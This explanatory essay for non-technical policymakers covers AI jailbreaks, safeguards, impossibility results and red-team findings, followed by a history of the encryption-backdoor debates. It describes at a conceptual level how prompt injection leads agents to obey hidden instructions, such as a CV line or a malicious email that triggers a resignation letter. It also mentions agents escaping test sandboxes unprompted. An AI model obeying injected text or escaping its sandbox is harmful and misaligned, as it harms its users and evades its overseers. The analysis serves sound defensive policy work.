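# Explaining AI Model Vulnerabilities to Policymakers Without Technical Training

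## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the decisions officials face

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. Most of the models involved are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out whole tasks for their users. Developers train these models to decline requests for help with, for example, building a weapon or breaking into a hospital's network, and they place further checks around the models. The training and the checks are together called safeguards. Safeguards block many harmful requests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, attackers consistently develop new attacks that work on the most advanced models.

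A legislator drafting a bill, a minister who can ban a product and an agency head whose staff want to buy one may all have to act on a report of a jailbreak, usually without being able to judge it themselves. In June 2026, for example, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after hearing of one way to bypass its safeguards, and the company took the model offline for everyone for more than two weeks.

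### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text by predicting what comes next. That text may include virology papers and security manuals, so the model can pick up dangerous knowledge. The developer then trains the model further towards a narrower goal, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters consistently prefer a refusal to a usable answer about nerve gas, the model learns to refuse such requests. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them.

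None of this deletes the knowledge from the model. Researchers have tried to remove it through machine unlearning, but *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a 2025 explainer for policymakers from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the current methods as incomplete, open to attack and damaging to the model's general performance. A refusal is therefore a strong learned tendency that can still be overcome.

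Suppose a publisher puts a chatbot on its website and trains it never to give away the endings of its detective novels. When one reader asks who killed the colonel, the chatbot politely declines to say. Another reader asks for the letter of apology that the murderer might send to the colonel's widow, and the chatbot writes one, signed by the gardener. The second reader has jailbroken the chatbot by finding a wording that its training had not covered, without breaking into a computer or changing the model.

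### What the other safeguards add

The publisher could add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each question and answer and blocks those it judges forbidden. The letter from the gardener would then have to get past a second system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers of this kind, trained to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, an error called a false positive. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it believed to be harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and it conceded that this would frustrate users.

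The trade-off is hardest where knowledge is dual use, meaning that the same help serves attackers and defenders. A company that wants to know whether criminals could get into its network hires people to try, and these people need the same software and advice as criminals. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign (such as debugging). The company says a legitimate break-in differs from a criminal one in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation, but the text of a request seldom proves either.

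Access controls address that gap because they depend on who the user is. Anthropic released a second version of the model behind Fable 5, called Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of organisations that it trusted to do defensive work. Monitoring comes later, when the developer keeps records, looks for patterns of misuse and closes accounts. Anthropic began to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

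Engineers call combining several imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) depicts the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, few of which line up. ARI calculates that if each of five layers stops 90 percent of attacks, and the layers fail independently, the chance of an attack getting through all five is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001 percent.

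That result depends heavily on the assumption that the layers fail independently. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, warns in its guide to attacks on AI that classifiers may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. If an attack that beats the first layer has an even chance against each of the other four, the probability that it beats all five is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.6 percent, more than 600 times the first figure. Anyone who gives a minister the first figure should also state the assumption behind it. Whatever the true figure is, the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

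### Four different problems that politics runs together

In political talk "jailbreak" can stand for at least four different events, and a government has different means against each.

In a jailbreak in the strict sense, a user tricks a model that its developer still runs. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can retrain a classifier, close accounts or switch the model off, and a government can press it to do so. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out a range of responses: patching the one jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, or cutting off public access. A government can also leave the model alone and help the likely targets strengthen their defences.

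Suppose the publisher had posted the whole model online for anyone to download. A reader could retrain his copy until it named murderers on request. This would remove the safeguard rather than get around it. NIST has a separate term for this, "fine-tuning circumvention". The press often calls the result a jailbroken model too, but "model with refusals removed" is clearer. The models that can be altered this way are called open-weight models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine the models' answers.

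A small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid techniques designed to make models resist harmful changes. They also report that altered open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

An order to patch or suspend an open-weight model after release comes too late, because nobody can recall the copies. Websites that host the files can delete them, which hinders casual users but does little against someone who has already saved the model. Officials can act more usefully before release, by deciding whether the developer must test the model with its refusals removed and whether it should give the model to a small group before everyone else. An official who asks what a developer has done so far may find little documentation. *Open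 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the documentation of open-weight models and finds a general absence of reporting on resistance to tampering.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the user is the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose AI system scores job applications. One applicant hides a line of text in his CV telling the system to approve him. The system may obey, since a language model processes its instructions and the CV as one stream of text. Closing accounts would not help, because the recruiter has done nothing wrong and the applicant never needed an account. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, so he recommends limiting the damage. He says a system that is reading a stranger's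 email should have no more powers at that moment than the stranger has. For a government, this is largely a question about the systems it buys. A ministry can decline to let one AI system both read the public's letters and make payments.

In the fourth event, an AI agent escapes its test environment during a task without anyone having prompted it to. An agent is a program that takes actions on its own towards a goal that someone has set for it. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that might, for instance, prevent them from posting to the internet or changing files. When an agent gets out unprompted, there is no attacker to ban or deceptive prompt to block. A government can instead influence how securely the developer builds the sandbox, what the developer lets the agent reach, and whether the developer must report an escape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*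 rates sandboxing as effective but notes that some agents are useful only if they can act in the outside world.

Official documents use these terms inconsistently too. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user and uses "indirect prompt injection" for cases like the CV, but it also uses "direct prompt injection" for attacks the user carries out. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, which is nearly NIST's definition of a jailbreak. A staff member who read both for a minister's briefing could reasonably conclude that jailbreaks and prompt injection are one problem with one remedy.

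### Who decides, and how they hear of it

Legislators write laws and budgets and question witnesses. Ministers, and cabinet secretaries in the United States, can issue orders under existing laws. Agency heads run the bodies that test, regulate or buy AI systems. All of them depend on staff, who read the documents first and shorten them, and the decision-maker may see only the shortened version. Some governments can also ask their own testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

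Many government offices can be involved. In the ten weeks to the end of June 2026, Anthropic dealt with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies. These offices have different duties, so there is no reason to expect the same facts to alarm all of them.

Officials can respond to a jailbreak by permitting the model, restricting it, legislating, funding something or waiting. ARI, for example, proposes more money for CAISI, independent audits of developers, and confidential channels for reporting security incidents. For open-weight models, legislators also have to decide whether to require more testing before release or to exempt the models from some reporting duties. The risk of waiting depends on the kind of model. If the developer still runs the model, an official can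 wait a month for better evidence and still restrict it afterwards, although she would have to explain any misuse in the meantime. Waiting until after an open-weight model is released amounts to permitting it.

Officials hear about jailbreaks through a few channels, each of which leaves something out. A phone call is quick but conveys little more than a claim and the caller's tone of voice. A closed briefing can include a demonstration and details that should not be published, but outsiders cannot check it. A public hearing is on the record, so a witness cannot show how an attack works, and the members are also thinking about voters. A written report has room for conditions and comparisons, but hurried readers skip them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this by opening its chapters with a short box of key points. CNAS proposes adding a monthly meeting of CAISI, the National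 Security Agency and the developers, so that officials would know the general state of attack and defence before any particular alarm.

### What engineers ask and what officials ask

An engineer who hears of a new jailbreak wants to know how much it unblocks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. The engineer also asks whether the jailbreak gives a beginner something usable and whether it would save an expert any time.

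Uplift, or capability gain, is what a person can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools already allow. If every review of the novel names the gardener, the jailbroken chatbot has provided no uplift, even if the letter embarrasses the publisher.

Officials start by asking whether a model is safe, who is responsible and what they should do now. These questions are reasonable, because a minister's legal powers apply to products and companies, not probabilities, and she will have to defend her choice to people who have never heard of uplift. But some risk remains in every model, so an engineer can't honestly answer "is it safe?" with a yes or no, and a careful "it depends" can sound evasive. The question of responsibility can be just as awkward, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it unclear who should be responsible when a stranger alters an open-weight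 model and does harm with it.

The two sets of questions conflicted directly in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic answered the government's order by arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. This is the developer's own account, and it addresses reach and uplift but not whether an official who has just heard of the bypass from a source she trusts should act before anyone has verified the comparison with other models.

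The comparison also deserves some suspicion, because a developer benefits from a baseline that makes its new model look safe. If each company compares its new model only with what is already on the market, every release can look acceptable while the total risk climbs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem about successive open-weight releases. An official who keeps asking whether the whole situation is safe may notice it sooner than an engineer who compares each model with the last.

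Hackers and developers sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened at all. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced that he had jailbroken it by prompting. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

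## Can jailbreaks be prevented entirely?

Anthropic disputed that one jailbreak, but it does not claim its models are immune. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all Anthropic employees, write that no defences are perfectly robust. An official could interpret that statement in several ways.

The claim that nobody can prevent jailbreaks is about models that stay useful, since a developer can prevent them all by switching a chatbot off or making it answer every message with "no". The claim has three versions. One is that mathematicians have proved prevention impossible. Another is that no known method achieves it. The third is that a developer could come close, but only by blocking more legitimate requests than its customers would tolerate.

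An official who believes full prevention has been proved impossible has no reason to fund research into it and should never require it by law. If no one has found a method yet, funding research might produce one. If the obstacle is that full prevention would also block legitimate requests, someone has to decide whose requests get blocked, and that is a political decision. Developers and testing institutes mostly say that no known method works, which is the best supported of the three claims.

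### Why a learned boundary has errors

The informal argument that jailbreaks can't be prevented entirely starts with how a model learns to refuse. Developers can't write a rule that separates every dangerous request from every harmless one, so they collect examples of both and train the model, or a classifier, to tell them apart. Training produces a dividing line, which engineers call a decision boundary, that fits the examples but is only approximate for every other request.

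Someone who writes 20 words, choosing each from a vocabulary of 10,000, can produce 10^80 different messages. Most of them are gibberish, but a billion training examples would still cover only a tiny share of the sensible ones. Better examples bring the line between requests the model answers and those it refuses closer to where the developer wants it. But, as CNAS argues, no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so some requests will end up on the wrong side.

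Ordinary users seldom run into such an error, but an attacker goes looking for one. Suppose one in every 10,000 wordings of a forbidden request succeeds. A person who tries 20 wordings has a 0.2 percent chance of success, while a program that tries 50,000 has a chance of more than 99 percent, if each try is independent. A low average error rate is therefore a poor measure of what a patient attacker can do.

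CNAS concludes that all models are vulnerable in principle. This is a good reason to expect errors but not a proof, and an attack can still fail. The error the attacker finds may unblock only something harmless, or a second safeguard may catch the answer. The developer may also cut the search short. If it closes each account after 100 blocked requests, the program in the example needs about 500 accounts to make its 50,000 tries. CNAS also says developers can strengthen their defences enough to make successful attacks difficult.

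### What the mathematical proofs assume

Some computer scientists have turned the intuition into theorems. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one and a badly behaved one that has very little weight. Each sentence of a prompt is then evidence about which source the text comes from.

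Suppose the bad source has a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of some prompt is twice as likely under the bad source as under the good one. After 20 sentences, the odds of the bad source have doubled 20 times, growing about a millionfold, so the two sources are about equally likely. After 30 sentences, the bad source is about a thousand times as likely as the good one. If the developer used training to reduce the bad source's weight to one in a billion, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt will still produce it.

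One premise of this theorem fits commercial models well, since training them to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Its division into two sources is a simplification, though. The theorem also concerns a model on its own, while a deployed model has classifiers around it and a company that can close accounts. And it proves only that a suitable prompt exists, not how long anyone would need to find it or whether the model's answer would be correct.

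*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge what a model's answer means. Those answers can include computer programs, and a classic result in computer science shows that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. No filter can therefore judge every possible answer correctly. In practice, a filter can refuse whatever it cannot interpret, but it will then block some harmless requests too.

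The most recent of these theorems comes closest to how companies build their safeguards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues assume that a filter has less computing power than the model it protects. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, they prove that for some models no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Developers want filters that need little computing power because they run them on so much traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' system, for example, needs only 3.5 percent of the computing power that the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers used.

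Yet the theorem applies to filters outside the model. The first check in Anthropic's system reads the protected model's internal calculations as the model writes, and sends about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a separate classifier. Only that second check is the kind of filter Ball and colleagues describe. Their proof also covers some possible models, and nobody can tell from it whether a particular commercial model is among them. A briefing that calls jailbreaks "mathematically inevitable" claims more about products on sale than these papers support.

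### What testers have found

The claim that no known method prevents all jailbreaks rests on attempts to break real systems. The longest public record of such attempts comes from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing and states that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably obtained forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

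The effort required has increased a great deal, however. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required the expert to develop a new attack.

A minister who is told about the fortyfold improvement should also be told that 7 hours is one working day. A hostile state can spend many times that long on an attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, so the improvement matters most against people with little skill and little help. The figure comes from comparing only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. It measures how long it took to get the model to comply, but a model that complies may still give an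 answer that is inaccurate or that a beginner could not use.

Models are easier to jailbreak outside that subject. Davies (2025), whose team at the institute does this work, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, times for recent models ranged from around 30 minutes to around 5 hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", but these gaps explain why the public gets contradictory news. A company can truthfully publish a strong result on the subject it defended on the same day that a user posts an easy jailbreak on another.

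The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak as they become more intelligent. Some researchers had hoped they would, because a more intelligent model could recognise a trick. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific reasoning accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The institute attributes improvements in resistance mostly to the money and effort that companies put into defences. An agency therefore can't assume that the most capable model on the market is also the best protected.

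The best result for defenders came in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues offered outside testers bounties to break the classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The testers were given eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that would draw answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, and none succeeded. However, after 30 hours one tester found a serious partial bypass that drew answers to more than five of the questions.

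The long run of failed attempts is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but it cannot show that no successful attack exists. Who is attacking and what tools they use can matter more than the number of attempts. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the previous version and also failed to find a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty programme then found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

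Three months later, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model, reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final setup worked. OpenAI also says the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks that other outside testers had found, but this does not show how many undiscovered jailbreaks remain.

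The 1,700-hour and six-hour results aren't directly comparable, because different testers measured different things. The January test concerned Anthropic's classifiers and weapons of mass destruction, while the April test concerned OpenAI's safeguards and hacking. CNAS does see a shift towards attackers in these months and connects it with an automated search technique that UK AISI developed in February 2026. It also cites Anthropic's report that UK AISI broke Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agentic tasks.

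These times depend on how much access the testers have. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the system that monitored them and have individual defences switched off. Such access helps testers find more weaknesses for the developer to fix, but a criminal would have none of it, so "six hours" or "seven hours" is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

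Tests that use only public techniques give a rather different ranking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a July press release from an AI security nonprofit, describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, assembled from more than 60 published techniques. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests on a given subject. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two, it had spent more than $14,200 without finding one.

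Fable 5 withstood every attack in one programme and failed within hours in another. FAR.AI recombined techniques that developers could already have read about, and it describes its standard as a minimum, whereas UK AISI's specialists can invent new techniques. FAR.AI's results are more useful to an official who wants to know whether a teenager with a list of tricks could break the model, and UK AISI's are more useful to one who worries about a foreign intelligence service.

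OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the model's system card, UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours and with extensive inside access. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the institute's earlier findings.

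OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but does not call it immune. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still gets past the model's refusals, and the remaining safeguards have to deal with it.

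For two years, defences have improved, but expert attackers have kept getting through. Davies expects this to continue. He says his team came up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against determined adversaries. He is judging current methods, and a future method could prove him wrong.

Imperfect safeguards still delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous capability will eventually be available in some system with weak protection. Strong defences on the leading models give governments time to strengthen the likely targets before that happens, while legitimate users can already benefit from the same capability.

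### What more blocking can buy

A developer can always make a classifier stricter. But if the publisher's chatbot refuses to discuss the colonel at all, it can't help a reader who wants a letter to the widow or a student writing an essay on the colonel's childhood. The claim is that preventing nearly all jailbreaks would mean refusing legitimate requests like these.

Protection against jailbreaks works better for some subjects than for others. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a category of misuse is easier to defend against when it has few benign uses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for detailed help with a biological weapon, so a strict filter on that subject inconveniences few people. Cybersecurity is much harder because so many requests could help either attackers or defenders. OpenAI concedes that its monitors may flag some valuable defensive work, and it offers verified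 defenders a separate route to the stronger capabilities.

But better engineering has made classifiers harder to break while reducing how often they refuse ordinary requests. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, about one request in 260. The version that Cunningham and colleagues tested in January 2026 refused 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, and was harder to break than the other versions they tested. The rate is low partly because few customers ask about nerve agents. A classifier for hacking would probably interrupt a security company far more often. OpenAI similarly claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

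A developer can also apply stricter limits only to some users. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, while other customers keep the more permissive setting. This spares most legitimate users the extra refusals, as long as OpenAI identifies the risky accounts correctly.

Heavy blocking does not guarantee safety either. UK AISI found a way through Fable 5's safeguards despite their cautious setting. None of the published tests shows how much a developer would have to block before expert attackers failed every time, or whether any level short of refusing nearly everything would be enough. If a developer says it could stop jailbreaks if it were willing to annoy its customers, it is claiming something that no developer has yet demonstrated in testing.

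### Why prompt injection is a poor guide

Two widely quoted statements from December 2025 are about prompt injection, a problem separate from jailbreaking in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. One of them mostly discusses a bad comparison.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly built website passes it to the database, which carries it out. Engineers can reliably prevent this by sending the website's command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

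Prompt injection differs from SQL injection, although David C has noticed that many security professionals assume the two work in much the same way. A language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can mark part of its input as data or train the model to give that part less weight, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. He therefore forecasts "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, but he does not claim to have proved it.

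An official who accepts the SQL comparison will expect a standard fix. She might set a deadline for suppliers to install it, treat any later incident as negligence, and stop paying for monitoring once everyone has complied. Her tender might require a system "free of prompt injection". An honest bidder could not promise this, and could lose the contract to one that does. David C advises buyers to beware of any product if the seller claims it can "stop" the attacks. He recommends that system owners treat prompt injection as a residual risk and consider not using a language model where that risk is too high.

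Websites came to depend on databases before most of them had dealt with SQL injection, and about a decade of breaches followed before safer habits became common. David C fears that organisations adding AI to most of their software are about to repeat this.

Two weeks after his post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the company's efforts to protect an AI agent that operates a web browser. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led it to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the attacks the company had found, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web.

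The comparison with scams sets better expectations, because people expect banks to keep fighting fraud but not to end it by a certain date. The comparison also suits OpenAI, which has a browser to promote, because it makes the remaining failures seem unavoidable. But while banks didn't make their customers gullible, OpenAI designed the agent and decides which actions it may take without asking the user first.

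Neither statement settles anything about jailbreaks, although people cite them as if they did. During the Fable 5 dispute, The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* cited OpenAI's warning to argue that Washington could not reasonably insist on an "unhackable" model. The article called prompt injection a related method, but David C's reasoning does not apply to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the instructions come from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey within limits, and the difficulty is deciding where those limits are. If engineers found a way to separate instructions from data, the recruiter's system could safely ignore the line hidden in the CV, but the reader could still ask for the gardener's letter.

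## An earlier dispute: encryption experts and governments

Years before chatbots had safeguards to bypass, experts told governments that nobody could give the police safe access to encrypted messages. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Police forces and intelligence agencies wanted to read such messages whenever a judge allowed it. Cryptographers replied that criminals and foreign spies could also use any access created for the police. Officials in the United States, Australia and Britain had to decide whether this was a real technical limit or an excuse.

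### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the US government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to a chip based on a design by the National Security Agency (NSA), and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices. Blaze worked in AT&T's research laboratories at the time and was sceptical of the plan.

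The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. It described the scheme as a "voluntary program", according to ACM (1994), a society of computer scientists. Manufacturers had a strong reason to take part. US law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms-export licence to sell strong encryption abroad, but it could export Clipper products freely.

Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. Each call also had a new key. The chip encrypted a copy of the call's key with the chip's key and sent the result with the call. Police with a warrant would record the call, read the chip's serial number from the attached data, and ask the two agencies for their halves of the chip's key. They could then decrypt the call's key and listen.

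Critics asked why criminals would use a telephone the government had said it could tap. They also asked who would protect the store of keys, and why anyone should pay for a special chip when software could increasingly do the same job.

In 1994 Blaze found a flaw, using a sample device that the NSA had given him. The receiving chip would not unscramble a call unless the attached data passed a check, but the check was so short that about one in 65,536 random strings would pass. A user could have a computer try strings until one passed. The call would then go through still encrypted, and the police would find nothing useful in the attached data. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

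The government's reply resembles what AI developers now say about jailbreaks. In NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, officials wrote that their researchers had known users could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this because it took substantial time and trouble. They quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a telephone call. They added that anyone so determined would use a different device. It is reasonable to argue that a safeguard can be worth having even if some people get around it, but their point about using a different device conceded much of what the critics had said about criminals.

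The flaw embarrassed the government but probably did not cause key escrow to fail. Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway, because Clipper required extra hardware just as encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around Clipper. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, date the end of the wider push for key escrow to 2000 and attribute it to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from some American allies. They also say that a 1997 report, which many of them had written, helped persuade policymakers. These accounts all come from opponents of key escrow, but Blaze had reason to exaggerate the effect of his own discovery and instead plays it down.

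Critics of Clipper had a specific device to test, but the officials who later renewed the demand for access to encrypted communications were much less willing to specify a design.

### "Keys Under Doormats" and the FBI's reply

By 2015 strong encryption had become the default on many phones and messaging apps. Some apps used end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company running the app can't read the messages even if a judge orders it to. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that Islamic State recruiters found Americans on Twitter and then moved them to such apps, where a court order got him only "gobbledygook".

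In *Keys under doormats*, 15 computer scientists responded to the renewed demand. Their argument starts with forward secrecy, a practice engineers were using at the time to improve security. An app uses a new key for each exchange and then deletes it, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last month's messages. Police access requires somebody to keep a key that still works later. If that key lets investigators read the past year's messages, a thief who steals it can read them too.

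Somebody also has to guard these keys, and whoever steals them can read everything the police can. Engineers would normally keep anything so valuable offline, but investigators wanted quick access. Abelson and colleagues pointed to the recent theft of personnel records from the US government's own Office of Personnel Management. They also described how unknown people misused the police-access feature of a telephone switch to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. When the NSA examined switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one submitted to it.

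The dispute was also about which governments would get access. A British app might have users in China, and the Chinese police could ask for a key as well.

Abelson and colleagues called the proposals "unworkable in practice" but did not prove this mathematically. They argued that guaranteeing access for the police creates a serious risk of access for criminals. They asked anyone proposing a rule to present concrete technical requirements first, so that experts could look for weaknesses.

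Comey testified to two Senate committees on 8 July 2015, the day after the paper came out. He told one of them that he had read the summary and gone through the rest "pretty quickly". That morning, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that his reaction when people said the problem couldn't be fixed was "Really?", according to the hearing transcript, *Going Dark* (2015). He said he did not think anyone had given it an honest, hard look.

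Comey made his best-known remark that afternoon. The Intercept (2015) quoted him as saying of the experts' objection, "I'm not sure they've really tried." The official transcript, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Counterterrorism, Counterintelligence, and the Challenges of "Going Dark"* (2018), has "we've" instead of "they've", which spreads the blame more widely. But Comey went on to say that America's innovators had not put their minds to the problem because nobody had given them an incentive. He also said, "Maybe the scientists are right."

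The officials had a better argument than the quotation suggests. Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, told the Judiciary Committee that many companies strongly encrypted their customers' messages but kept the ability to read them, so that they could sell advertisements or scan for malicious software. These companies could obey a court order without building special access for the government. If they considered their systems secure enough, why was the same arrangement unacceptable elsewhere? Abelson and colleagues answered that such access is also a weakness, and cited Chinese hackers who had got into Google's database of surveillance targets. That example shows a risk, but not that the risk is always too high, and millions of people use services that carry it.

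Comey also noted that people had told Silicon Valley's founders that their dreams were too hard to achieve. He gave no example from security, but cryptography has a good one. Until the 1970s, cryptographers generally assumed that two people needed to share a secret key before they could communicate privately. Whitfield Diffie, who later co-wrote the 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats", helped show that they did not. "Keys Under Doormats" did not rely on such an assumption, but gave specific reasons why police access would create risks. An official who is told that something is impossible can ask whether the claim rests on an assumption or on specific reasons.

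She can also ask who benefits from it. Senator Patrick Leahy, who cited the scientists' paper approvingly, recalled an earlier bill that internet companies had defeated by warning of a threat to privacy. About a week later, he said, one of the biggest turned out to be mining its own customers' data to sell advertisements. A company may say it can't read messages when it chose to build its product that way. The 2015 paper came mostly from academics, so this suspicion applies less to it than to the companies that quoted it.

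Senator Ron Wyden got further than most by asking whether, if somebody kept a stockpile of keys, Comey could guarantee that no hostile foreign actor would ever steal them. "Surely not," Comey answered, but he added that he was not proposing a stockpile or any other technical solution. Senator Martin Heinrich thought it would be very hard to settle anything without a specific proposal. He recalled that the attempt in the 1990s had failed once it was tied to a particular technology.

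In October 2015 the White House said it was "not seeking legislation at this time", as Reuters reported in *Obama backs away from law to access encrypted information* (2015). The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, reported that the administration had concluded it could not give American agencies access without creating an opening for China, Russia and criminals. This conclusion is the clearest sign in the dispute that the experts' argument persuaded a government. Politics may also have helped, since the House of Representatives had voted overwhelmingly that June to stop agencies from mandating back doors.

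The conclusion did not hold for long in Congress. After a mass shooting killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, leading lawmakers promised a law forcing companies to provide access. The FBI then got into an iPhone used by one of the attackers. By May 2016 the push for a law was dead, according to Reuters' *Here's Where The Push for Encryption Law Is* (2016). Breaking into the phone weakened the claim that investigators were helpless without a new law, though it did not refute the cryptographers, who had objected to a way into everyone's messages.

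### The laws of mathematics and "technically feasible"

In July 2017 Malcolm Turnbull, Australia's prime minister, announced a law requiring technology companies to help the police read encrypted messages. A journalist asked him whether the laws of mathematics would trump the laws of Australia. Turnbull replied that the laws of mathematics were "very commendable" but that only Australian law applied in Australia. The Independent reported that some people on Twitter called him "Orwellian".

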